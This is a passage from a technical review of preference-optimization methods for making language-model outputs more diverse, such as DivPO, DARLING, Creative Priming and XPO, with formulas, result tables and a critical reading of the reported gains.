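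The other two measures of rarity gave a similar trade-off. At $\rho=0.3$, word frequency produced 43.7 distinct words and the language model's judgement produced 42.3, both with win rates of about 72%. Log-probability produced 44.4 at $\rho=0.2$, with a win rate of 76%. Neither changing DPO's $\beta$ nor raising the starting model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, gave more diversity than DivPO at the same quality.

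For full stories, the researchers passed each model's keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph around them. With $\rho$ around 0.1, DivPO's stories matched those of DPO and SFT in quality and were more diverse. At higher values of $\rho$, they were also more diverse than stories written from the original model's own keywords, but slightly lower in quality. Because the original model wrote every story, the experiment measures the variety of the keywords more than any new storytelling ability.

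### General instructions

A more practical experiment used 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and pools of 32 responses. Lanchantin and colleagues again counted distinct words, this time across 32 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. DPO reduced the count from 1,393 to 995, but its answers were also 28% shorter, which could explain much of the drop. Compression gives firmer evidence that DPO reduced diversity, because more repetitive text compresses further. A file-compression program shrank the starting model's answers to 25% of their original size and DPO's to 19%.

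DivPO with $\rho=0.4$ used 46.2% more distinct words than DPO in answers that were 12% longer. Its length-corrected win rate was 42.29%, compared with 41.30% for DPO. The 2.4% improvement reported in the abstract is relative. The absolute difference is one percentage point, and each model's uncorrected win rate had a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the result supports equal quality better than higher quality. At $\rho=0.5$, the win rate fell to 31.31% and answers became twice as long as DPO's. If the experiment summed log-probabilities over tokens, as DivPO's general formula does, long answers would have counted as rare.

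### New wording and new ideas

Most of these measurements count words, so they don't distinguish a new idea from an unusual phrasing of an old one. DivPO's keywords for the title "The Eyes of the World" include "Perspicacious", "Maelstrom" and "Ennui", and one of its stories for another title, "The City of Lost Sounds", contains the phrases "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies". ArmoRM hardly penalized such language. For the first title, DivPO's and DPO's keywords both averaged 0.151, and for the second, DivPO's stories averaged 0.175, compared with 0.180 for DPO's. Using one reward model both to choose pairs and to judge the results makes this problem harder to detect.

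An independent test with a different measure found much smaller benefits. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, trained three models on open-ended prompts and evaluated them with NoveltyBench, which sorts ten answers to a prompt into groups that are equivalent in function and counts the groups. Rewording an answer therefore adds nothing to the score. In the table, the base model is the version before instruction training, the instruct model is the starting point for preference training, and ReDiPO is the researchers' own method:

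| Model | Base | Instruct | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO did not meaningfully increase the number of distinct answers over the instruct model. On Llama it did prevent most of the loss of distinct answers that DPO caused, which is the narrower aim of the method. When asked to invent a monster for a game, Qwen3-4B produced lost-child spirits with names such as "Glimmerwisp" and "Glimmermaw" after DivPO, much as it had before. These were single training runs, and Samuel and colleagues implemented DivPO themselves, with different prompts and a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Forty Shades of Blue* is more favourable to DivPO.

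A 2026 paper uses reinforcement learning to train one model to answer under several numbered roles. On Qwen3-8B, the trained model's semantic diversity was 76% higher than the best DivPO model's and at least 155% higher than the starting model's, which implies that DivPO also raised diversity.

How much diversity DPO removes also depends on earlier training. Qwen3-4B had lost most of its diversity before the experiment began, and DPO did not reduce it further. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. When SFT used news articles instead, diversity was 0.30 both after SFT and after DPO.

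### Widening the pool

DivPO can choose only among responses the model already writes. Pan and colleagues note that the DPO loss has no explicit term that raises the probability of a good response absent from the pairs. Larger pools helped DivPO only a little. In a test by Lanchantin and colleagues at $\rho=0.1$, models trained with pools of 16, 32 and 64 responses used 1,248, 1,321 and 1,326 distinct words, respectively.

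ReDiPO takes extra candidates from the base model, which still gives answers that later training has suppressed. Samuel and colleagues sample 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model, and the instruct model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style. After removing unsafe and low-scoring candidates, they measure how far each response lies from its nearest neighbour:

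$$D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\ne i}\,\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

where sim is the similarity in meaning. They pair only responses with similar rewards, prefer the one with the higher $D$, and keep the quarter of pairs with the largest differences. Unlike DivPO in the boat example, ReDiPO can therefore set "Second Mortgage" directly against "Sea Breeze".

An experiment on OLMo-3-7B gives good evidence that choosing pairs by novelty matters. When trained on random pairs from the same candidates, the model averaged 5.76 distinct answers, close to the instruct model's 5.57 and well below ReDiPO's 7.43. Without the rewriting step, ReDiPO averaged 6.64. Both variants kept the base model's answers in the pool, so they don't show how well the pairing rule works on the instruct model's answers alone.

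Despite these gains, Llama became worse at following explicit instructions, such as length limits. Its accuracy on a test of these instructions fell from 74.3% to 68.4% with ReDiPO and to 60.4% with DivPO. Attacks on Llama succeeded 22.5% of the time before training, 36.7% after DPO, 25.0% after DivPO and 19.2% after ReDiPO. ReDiPO's safety filter may explain its lower rate, so this is not evidence that diversity itself makes a model safer.

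### Different solutions to mathematics problems

In mathematics, checking the final answer is a firmer test of quality than a reward model's score. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) improves Mistral-7B over six rounds of training on its own solutions. Each round sorts new solutions into correct and incorrect and pools them with those from all earlier rounds. An algorithm then removes outliers, solutions whose meaning is far from the rest. From the remaining solutions, DIVE picks one at random and repeatedly adds whichever most increases the diversity of the selection. It chooses both the preferred and rejected halves of the pairs this way, then trains on them with DPO plus an SFT term.

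Removing outliers puts a limit on novelty that DivPO lacks. Qin and colleagues added this step after finding that selection for diversity alone could reduce accuracy. With 50 samples per question in each round, they compared DIVE with the same training without its selection and pooling. The diversity figures are for correct solutions:

| Test | Method | Distinct word sequences | Semantic diversity | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
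|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH (harder problems) | Ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH (harder problems) | DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE made solutions more varied but barely changed accuracy. It solved slightly fewer problems when given 50 attempts at each, even though variety should help most with that many attempts. The added variety may therefore be mostly different routes to answers the model could already find. The figures come from each method's best round, which makes small differences in accuracy even less reliable.

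Reusing solutions from earlier rounds gave more diversity than drawing extra new ones, and it required 60 samples per question over six rounds instead of 210. This fits the expectation that drawing more samples cannot easily recover responses that training has already made very rare.

### Rarity or contrast

Some of the benefit of these methods may come from contrast between the two responses in a pair, whichever of them is rare. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, choose two responses from a large pool before anyone judges them. They maximise

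$$s(y_1)+s(y_2)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y_1,y_2)$$

where $s$ is a response's average similarity to the rest of the pool. The method thus looks for two typical responses that differ from each other, and a judge then decides which is better. Rarity earns no credit.

Jinnai and Honda trained Mistral-7B on these pairs and used a reward model to compare it with the SFT model. With $\lambda=0$, which ignores the difference between the two responses, the trained model won 55.3% of comparisons, fewer than the 57% to 58% it won when trained on randomly chosen pairs. With $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2, it won about 60%. The gains were smaller under a second reward model. These comparisons measured the quality of the trained model's answers, not their diversity. The results are consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause displacement. A DivPO pair may also contain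 more dissimilar responses than a DPO pair, so any gain in quality over DPO may not be due to rarity.

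## Adding novelty to the loss or the reward

DivPO uses rarity only to choose the pairs, and the DPO loss then treats every pair alike. The training objective can also include novelty directly, either as a weight on each pair in a fixed dataset or as part of the reward for responses the model writes during training.

### Weighting each pair by deviation

Chung and colleagues multiply the DPO loss for each pair by the deviation of its preferred response, $\delta_w$, and call the result Diversified DPO:

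$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair with a weight of 2 counts twice as much in the loss as it would in ordinary DPO, and a pair with a weight of zero has no effect.

They make the same change to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a response are $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$. Diversified ORPO weights both the SFT term and the comparison:

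$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DORPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_w\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda\,\delta_w\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Diversified DPO has no SFT term, so likelihood displacement can still make unusual preferred responses rarer.

The researchers compute a response's deviation as the average cosine distance between its embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, and the embeddings of all other responses to the same prompt. One embedding model captures meaning, and another captures style, in the sense of whether the same person might have written two texts. For each prompt, they rescale the distances so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. To combine meaning and style, they multiply the two rescaled scores and take the square root. Finally, they multiply all the scores for a prompt by a constant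 that makes the resulting weights average 1.

If three stories have average distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the most typical story adds nothing to the loss when it wins, however good it is. If a prompt has only two stories, their distances are equal and both weights are 1, so the method is the same as DPO. This was the case for at least half of the prompts in the training data.

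### What the weight does to the ideal policy

The weight can act as a novelty bonus. Suppose judges compare responses A and B many times and prefer A in a share $p$ of cases. If $m$ is A's lead in implicit reward, the average weighted loss is

$$-p\,\delta_A\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\delta_B\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest when

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{\delta_A}{\delta_B}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first term is the difference between the two rewards, so weighting has the same effect as adding $\log\delta$ to the reward of each response. In the earlier example, the reference model made A 100 times as likely as B, and B needed a bonus of 0.46 to become as likely as A. Giving B a weight 1.6 times as large as A's would provide that bonus. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Chung and colleagues used, a weight twice as large as A's would make B ten times as likely as A.

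In practice, training is unlikely to reach this optimum. Most stories in the data appear in only one pair, with only one verdict, so the weight mainly determines which pairs the model learns from fastest.

### Stories from Reddit

The data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others write the stories. The training set held 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts, and the preferred story in each pair was chosen by readers' upvotes. Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured quality with a reward model that predicts upvotes, though its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the real scores.

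Compared with DPO, weighting by meaning made stories more diverse in meaning, and weighting by style made them more diverse in style. Quality mostly held up, but it fell for Llama with the meaning weight and for Mistral with the style weight. The Decoder's news article *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that, overall, diversity rose 23% and quality scores fell 5%.

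Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged Diversified DPO's sets more diverse than DPO's in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%. They found the best story in Diversified DPO's set 50% of the time and in DPO's 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judges read 100-word summaries, so these results mostly reflect the plots rather than the prose. The judges also agreed poorly about diversity, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

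The judges rated Diversified DPO's stories as more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison. The training data probably account for much of this difference, because ordinary DPO trained on the same data also produced more diverse stories than GPT-4o.

When the researchers allowed at most four stories per prompt, quality dropped. They suspected that the zero weights caused this, because they remove a larger share of pairs when there are few stories. Raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but reduced diversity somewhat. When more stories were allowed per prompt, Diversified DPO produced more diverse stories than DivPO, though DivPO's often scored slightly higher on quality.

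### Four scores in one loss

Creative Preference Optimization, from Ismayilzada and colleagues, replaces the single weight with a sum of four scores for the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CrPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[c_w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad c_w=\lambda_d D+\lambda_n N+\lambda_s S+\lambda_q Q$$

The coefficients $\lambda$, which the researchers call injection weights, set how much each score counts. With $\lambda_d=1$ and the other coefficients at 0, the loss has the same form as Diversified DPO's. Before combining the scores, the researchers rescale each to run from 0 to 1.

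| Score | Formula | How they compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | $D=\text{average of }1-\cos(y_w,y_i)$ | Embedding distance from the other preferred responses to the prompt |
| Novelty | $N=\lvert \text{DSI}(y_w)-\text{DSI}(Y_x)\rvert$ | DSI is the average distance in meaning between a text's words, and $Y_x$ is the set of preferred responses |
| Surprise | $S=2^{-\log P(y_w\mid x)}$ | $P$ is the probability under Gemma-2-27B |
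| Quality | $Q=R(x,y_w)$ | $R$ is an existing reward model |

Their dataset, MuCE, contains more than 200,000 responses that people gave in psychological tests of creativity, with tasks such as inventing uses for a rope or explaining why dogs like one friend and cats another. At least two raters scored each response for creativity. The researchers built 42,058 pairs for 142 prompts from the English responses, and the response with the higher creativity score was always the preferred one. Originality therefore affects both which response is preferred and how much the pair counts in training. Even a model trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO outperformed GPT-4o and other commercial models on the automatic creativity measures.

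On prompts held out from training, each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best on the score used to train it, and most versions beat DPO on all the creativity scores. Adding the quality score improved quality but reduced the gain on the other score. The tests used the same formulas for diversity, novelty and surprise as the training, so they show that the method raises those scores but not that readers find the responses more creative.

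The researchers also recruited 15 people online for 320 comparisons, in which participants chose the more creative completion of one of four opening phrases. The version with diversity, novelty and surprise beat every baseline, including DPO, while the version with all four scores did slightly worse. For "At a sleepover we", the first version wrote about a rollercoaster made of air mattresses. The result may not hold for typical completions, because participants saw only each model's four best for each phrase, as ranked by the sum of the automatic scores. It also may not hold for tasks longer than a sentence.

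The effect of the injection weights is hard to interpret. Ismayilzada and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and usually got the largest gains at 0.5. If these runs used one score at a time, changing its weight would only scale the whole loss, which changes the size of training steps but not the pairs' relative influence.

They also noticed that their models gave unsafe or toxic responses more often, even to prompts that did not ask for them. The preference data included 424 pairs from tests of malevolent creativity, in which people think up harmful ideas. The data or the creativity scores could be the cause, since there is no measured rate of such responses for ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs.

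Measures based on words or embeddings can miss other kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs of stories and their types of opening became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity.

### Rewards within a group of responses

A fixed dataset gives the model no feedback on its own new responses. Online reinforcement learning does, and a common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The advantage of each response is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

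$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy and usually adds a KL penalty.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change the reward in a method called DARLING. A classifier trained on human judgements sorts the group into clusters of responses that mean the same thing. If $n_i$ responses are in the same cluster as response $i$, including itself, the reward is

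$$r_i=\text{quality}_i\times\frac{G-n_i}{G-1}$$

The fraction is the share of the other responses that differ in meaning from this one. For example, in a group of four jokes about programming, two that both play on the word "bug" each get 2/3, and the other two, which each differ from all the others, get 1.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, adapted Diversified DPO to the same setting and called it Diversified GRPO. It uses the average embedding distance to the other responses:

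$$r_i=\sigma\left(\frac{s_i-T}{\tau}\right)\times\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward model's score, $T$ is a threshold, $\tau$ sets how gradually scores near the threshold change the result, and $d$ is the cosine distance. The first factor is close to 0 for scores well below $T$ and close to 1 for scores well above it.

### Why multiplying differs from adding

Suppose a user wants a name for a black cat and the model writes four answers. The quality scores are invented for illustration. The last column is the sum of each answer's quality score and the share of answers in the group that differ from it, after both are standardised within the group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

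| Answer | Quality | Share that differ | GRPO advantage, quality only | Product | Product minus group mean | Standardised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Midnight." | 0.9 | 0.67 | +0.93 | 0.60 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| "Midnight, as she's so dark." | 0.7 | 0.67 | +0.19 | 0.47 | −0.05 | −0.81 |
| "Marmite." | 0.8 | 1 | +0.56 | 0.80 | +0.28 | +1.56 |
| "Name the of nine." | 0.2 | 1 | −1.67 | 0.20 | −0.32 | −0.67 |

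With quality alone, training reinforces "Midnight" most. Both ways of including diversity favour "Marmite" instead. Adding diversity to quality gives the nonsense answer as much credit for being different as "Marmite", so training discourages the second "Midnight" answer more than the nonsense. Multiplying the two makes that credit depend on quality, so having no duplicate raises the product by 0.27 for "Marmite" but only 0.07 for the nonsense.

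Multiplying quality by novelty also has weaknesses. If all the answers in a group mean the same thing, every product is zero and the model learns nothing about quality from that group. Many reward models also give negative scores, which reverse the incentive for novelty. If two answers both score −2, the one with no duplicate would get −2 and the one with a duplicate would get −1.33, the higher reward. Diversified GRPO avoids the second problem because its quality factor is never negative.

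Li and colleagues found little difference in practice between adding the two scores and multiplying them. They chose multiplication partly because it needs no adjustment for the scores' different scales.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores the diversity of a whole group of responses at once. It bases its measure on determinantal point processes, which use the determinant of a matrix of similarities between responses. The determinant is zero if any two responses are identical, whereas the average distance between responses can stay high in a group made up of two very different answers, each repeated several times.

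### DARLING's own results

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They measured quality by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and diversity by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench:

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
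| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality times share of unique word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Quality plus semantic diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them and had the highest win rate. Only part of DARLING's 6.4-point lead over GRPO in win rate is due to the diversity reward, because DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation, which alone raised GRPO's win rate by 3.8 points. That change added only 0.2 distinct answers, so the diversity reward accounts for the gain in variety.

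Reward models are noisy, so if all the responses in a group are about equally good, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards turns meaningless differences into large advantages. When Li and colleagues put this division back into DARLING, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with a win rate of 80.4% and 4.26 distinct answers after DARLING, compared with 73.3% and 2.31 after GRPO. However, DARLING did not improve the 8B model's win rate on a set of hard prompts. The model won 33.9% of comparisons after GRPO and 31.1% after DARLING, a difference within the margin of error.

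In mathematics, a response scored 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competitions. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 14B model. It raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. DIVE, which chose varied solutions for DPO pairs, had brought no such gain with 50 attempts.

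The measure of diversity affected the result. When the reward counted unique word sequences, the 4B model sometimes switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. These changes increased the reward without giving another way to solve the problem, and the model's accuracy on one attempt fell slightly below GRPO's.

### The argument against reinforcing novel responses

Albalak and colleagues argue that any method of this kind faces a "creative paradox". Rewarding a novel response makes the model more likely to give it, and a response the model gives often is no longer novel for that model. They conclude that training should reinforce the process that leads to novel responses instead of the responses themselves.

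DARLING and Diversified GRPO partly counter this effect because they recalculate diversity in every group. Under DARLING, an answer in a group of eight keeps its full quality score if no other response shares its meaning. It keeps 4/7 of the score if four responses, including itself, share that meaning, and none if all eight do. The problem is more serious for a reward based on distance from a fixed set of old responses. A new answer that becomes a habit stays just as far from that set, so its reward doesn't fall.

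Creative Priming trains a second model, the primer, to write a short piece of advice for each prompt. A frozen response model then answers the prompt with that advice in its context. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer suggested an object that should not exist in that era. The response model described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

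GRPO trains the primer on groups of eight pieces of advice, each of which the response model uses to write eight answers. The reward for a piece of advice is a product of six scores:

$$C\times D_{\text{same}}\times D_{\text{other}}\times J\times D^{\text{advice}}_{\text{same}}\times D^{\text{advice}}_{\text{other}}$$

$C$ is quality times deviation, averaged over the eight answers, where deviation is the distance from responses the model gave before training. $D_{\text{same}}$ measures how much these answers differ from each other, and $D_{\text{other}}$ measures how much they differ from answers written with other advice. $J$ is a judge model's score for the advice itself. The last two scores reward advice that differs from other advice for the same prompt and from advice for other prompts. The paradox could also apply to advice, since rewarding a good piece of advice makes it more common.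 These diversity scores counteract that.

### Counting novel, good and distinct answers

Albalak and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, with 64 answers to each of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts. They first discarded every answer that was no better than the original model's average for the prompt, or that lay too close to one of 64 answers from the original model. They then counted the clusters of different meaning among the rest. Some versions of each method included deviation in the training reward and others did not:

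| Method | Deviation rewarded | Quality | All distinct answers | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 90.5 | 18.1 | |
| Untrained primer | | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | No | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | No | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative Priming | No | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Diversified GRPO | Yes | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | Yes | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
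| Creative Priming | Yes | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative Priming's count of 22.8 is 39% higher than DARLING's 16.4 and three times Diversified GRPO's 7.6. The researchers tested their own method with a count they had designed, and they also ran the competing methods. The count requires answers to differ from the original model's, which the published version of DARLING is not designed to produce. DARLING's count rose from 1.8 to 16.4 once its reward included this difference.

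The results with the untrained primer show the effect of varying the input alone. Each of the 64 answers followed different advice, whereas Diversified GRPO and DARLING answered the same prompt 64 times. Only 4.5 answers passed the test with the untrained primer, so most of Creative Priming's result came from training the primer. Even a trained primer sometimes had no effect. When the request was for a dad joke, one long piece of advice still led to the familiar joke about a scarecrow who is outstanding in his field.

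### The drop in quality

Diversified GRPO with the deviation reward lowered quality from 90.5 to 77.3. Answers averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the original model. When asked about the coolest unsolved problem, the trained model once replied "primes + even numbers = infinity", which the judge model scored 11 out of 100. Short, odd fragments can have embeddings far from those of ordinary answers, and the quality factor did not penalize them enough.

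Albalak and colleagues tried to fix this by raising the quality factor to a power, which penalizes low quality more heavily. Powers of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gave quality scores of 76.5, 80.1 and 78.2, all far below the original model's. They take this as evidence that directly rewarding a response model forces a trade-off between quality and creativity.

Another possible explanation is the form of the quality factor. With the threshold at −5 and $\tau=1$, a response that scores −2 gets a factor of 0.95, and squaring it gives 0.91. If most responses score well above the threshold, raising the factor to a power hardly changes their rewards. A higher threshold, or a factor that keeps rising with quality, might have worked better.

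Larger groups did not solve the problem either. With groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses, Diversified GRPO produced 7.6, 7.9, 15.3 and 9.7 novel, good and distinct answers. Deviation from the original model rose steadily, from 25.6 to 33.5 on a 100-point scale, while the answers' diversity fell from 34.0 to 28.6. This is consistent with the paradox if the trained model repeats new kinds of answers that are far from its original ones. But the number of novel, good and distinct answers nearly doubled between groups of 16 and 32 before it fell, and with one run at each size, it is hard to establish a firm limit.

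### DARLING's fading diversity

DARLING's original recipe uses ten passes over the training data, but Albalak and colleagues trained the other two methods for only two passes. They therefore also tested DARLING after every second pass. Without the deviation reward, the number of distinct answers rose to 26.5 after four passes and fell to 20.5 after ten. Quality rose from 92.0 after two passes to 94.9 after eight, then fell to 93.6 after ten. Longer training reversed most of the early gain in variety, though the number of distinct answers stayed above the original model's 18.1.

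With deviation in the reward, distinct answers peaked at 29.9 after six passes and fell to 28.1 after ten. The main measure, the count of answers that were novel, good and distinct, was highest at the end.

The two studies agree more than the large gap in the main count suggests. Li and colleagues found that DARLING gave better answers than the starting model and about as many distinct ones (5.49 compared with 5.28). Albalak and colleagues found much the same on Qwen3-8B, with 20.5 distinct answers compared with 18.1, and quality of 93.6 compared with 90.5. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model with ordinary GRPO, so their results do not show how much loss of diversity DARLING prevented, which was its main benefit in Li and colleagues' experiment.

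### Using the primer with other models

Because the primer only writes advice, it also works with models it was not trained with. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the primer increased the number of distinct answers by a factor of 4.5 to 10.

Prompting without a trained primer can achieve some of this. Verbalized sampling prompts a model to give several unlikely answers at once, with an estimated probability for each. It gave 23.9 distinct answers with Sonnet 4.6 and 24.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, more than the primer's 18.4. But more of the primer's answers passed the checks for quality and deviation, 16.8 to 10.1 with Sonnet and 10.4 to 8.2 with Opus. Combining the two methods raised both counts above 32.

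Writing the primer's advice before each answer takes extra computation. The primer also leaves the response model unchanged, so it cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks.

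## Bonuses for exploring responses the model seldom gives

A reward for variety within a sampled group can only reinforce responses that are in the sample. Exploration bonuses are meant to change what the model samples next, so that judges compare responses that have little preference data.

### The online loop and optimism

In each round of online preference training, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a judge compares them, and training updates the model on the comparisons. Ordinary online DPO does not seek out untested responses, so they appear only through random sampling, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration.

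They prove that online DPO can be very slow. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 32 rounds when $\beta=0.03$ and about 134,000 when $\beta=0.01$. The result therefore matters most when the KL penalty is weak and the policy can move far from the reference model.

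The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating a poorly tested option as though it were as good as the evidence allows. Suppose judges have compared the breadcrumbs answer from the earlier example 900 times, which puts its reward between 0.55 and 0.65, and the French toast answer only twice, so its reward could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends, 0.65 and 1, and tries the French toast answer. If that answer is good, the learner has found something better, and if it is bad, the new comparisons narrow the range and the learner stops trying it.

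Such ranges are very hard to compute for a large neural network, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out. They and others instead bias the estimate of the reward:

$$\max_r\;-\mathcal{L}(r)+\alpha\,V(r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits the comparisons. $V(r)$ is the highest average reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could get if $r$ were correct, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. A high reward for a well-tested response would contradict the data, but for an untested response it increases $\mathcal{L}(r)$ only slightly. Three methods from May 2024 implement this idea as an extra term in the DPO loss.

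### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues' method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), works as follows:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y$.
2. A judge picks the better response, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. Training fits the policy to all the pairs so far by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{w,i}-\Delta_{l,i})\big)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

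The first sum is the DPO loss. The second is the bonus, which lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, whether they were preferred or rejected. Lowering the probability of a preferred response increases the DPO loss, which limits how much the bonus can lower it.

The link to optimism comes from the formula for the ideal policy, which can be rearranged to give the highest KL-penalised reward available for a prompt:

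$$V(x)=r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

Suppose $\tilde y$ has a reward of 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$. The formula gives $V=0.7$ if the policy has lowered the log-probability of $\tilde y$ by 2, and $V=1$ if it has lowered it by 5. Giving the reference model's response less probability therefore amounts to assuming that other responses are better.

XPO has a guarantee on its sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to get close to the best policy. The policy's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The number needed also grows with coverability, the smallest $C$ for which one fixed distribution over responses gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any allowed policy could give it. Unlike passive exploration in the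 two-response example, XPO does not need exponentially more comparisons as $\beta$ shrinks.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model.
- The network can represent the ideal policy.
- No allowed policy changes a response's probability by more than a fixed factor from the reference model's, so a response with zero probability stays out of reach.
- Every training step finds the exact minimum of the loss.

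Gradient descent cannot guarantee finding the minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. The bound on the shortfall also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards, and this factor is about 22,000 when the range is 5. The theorem therefore shows how the need for data grows, but it cannot be used to predict how much data a real training run will need.

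Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, add exploration bonuses to DPO-style training that also limits how harmful or otherwise undesirable responses are on average. Their guarantees likewise don't require the initial data to cover good responses.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The DPO baseline used the same procedure without the bonus:

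| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO gained 2.0 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating training with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. A simpler form of exploration did about as well, but used four times more responses than XPO. An existing model from the same starting point, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

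### SELM and VPO

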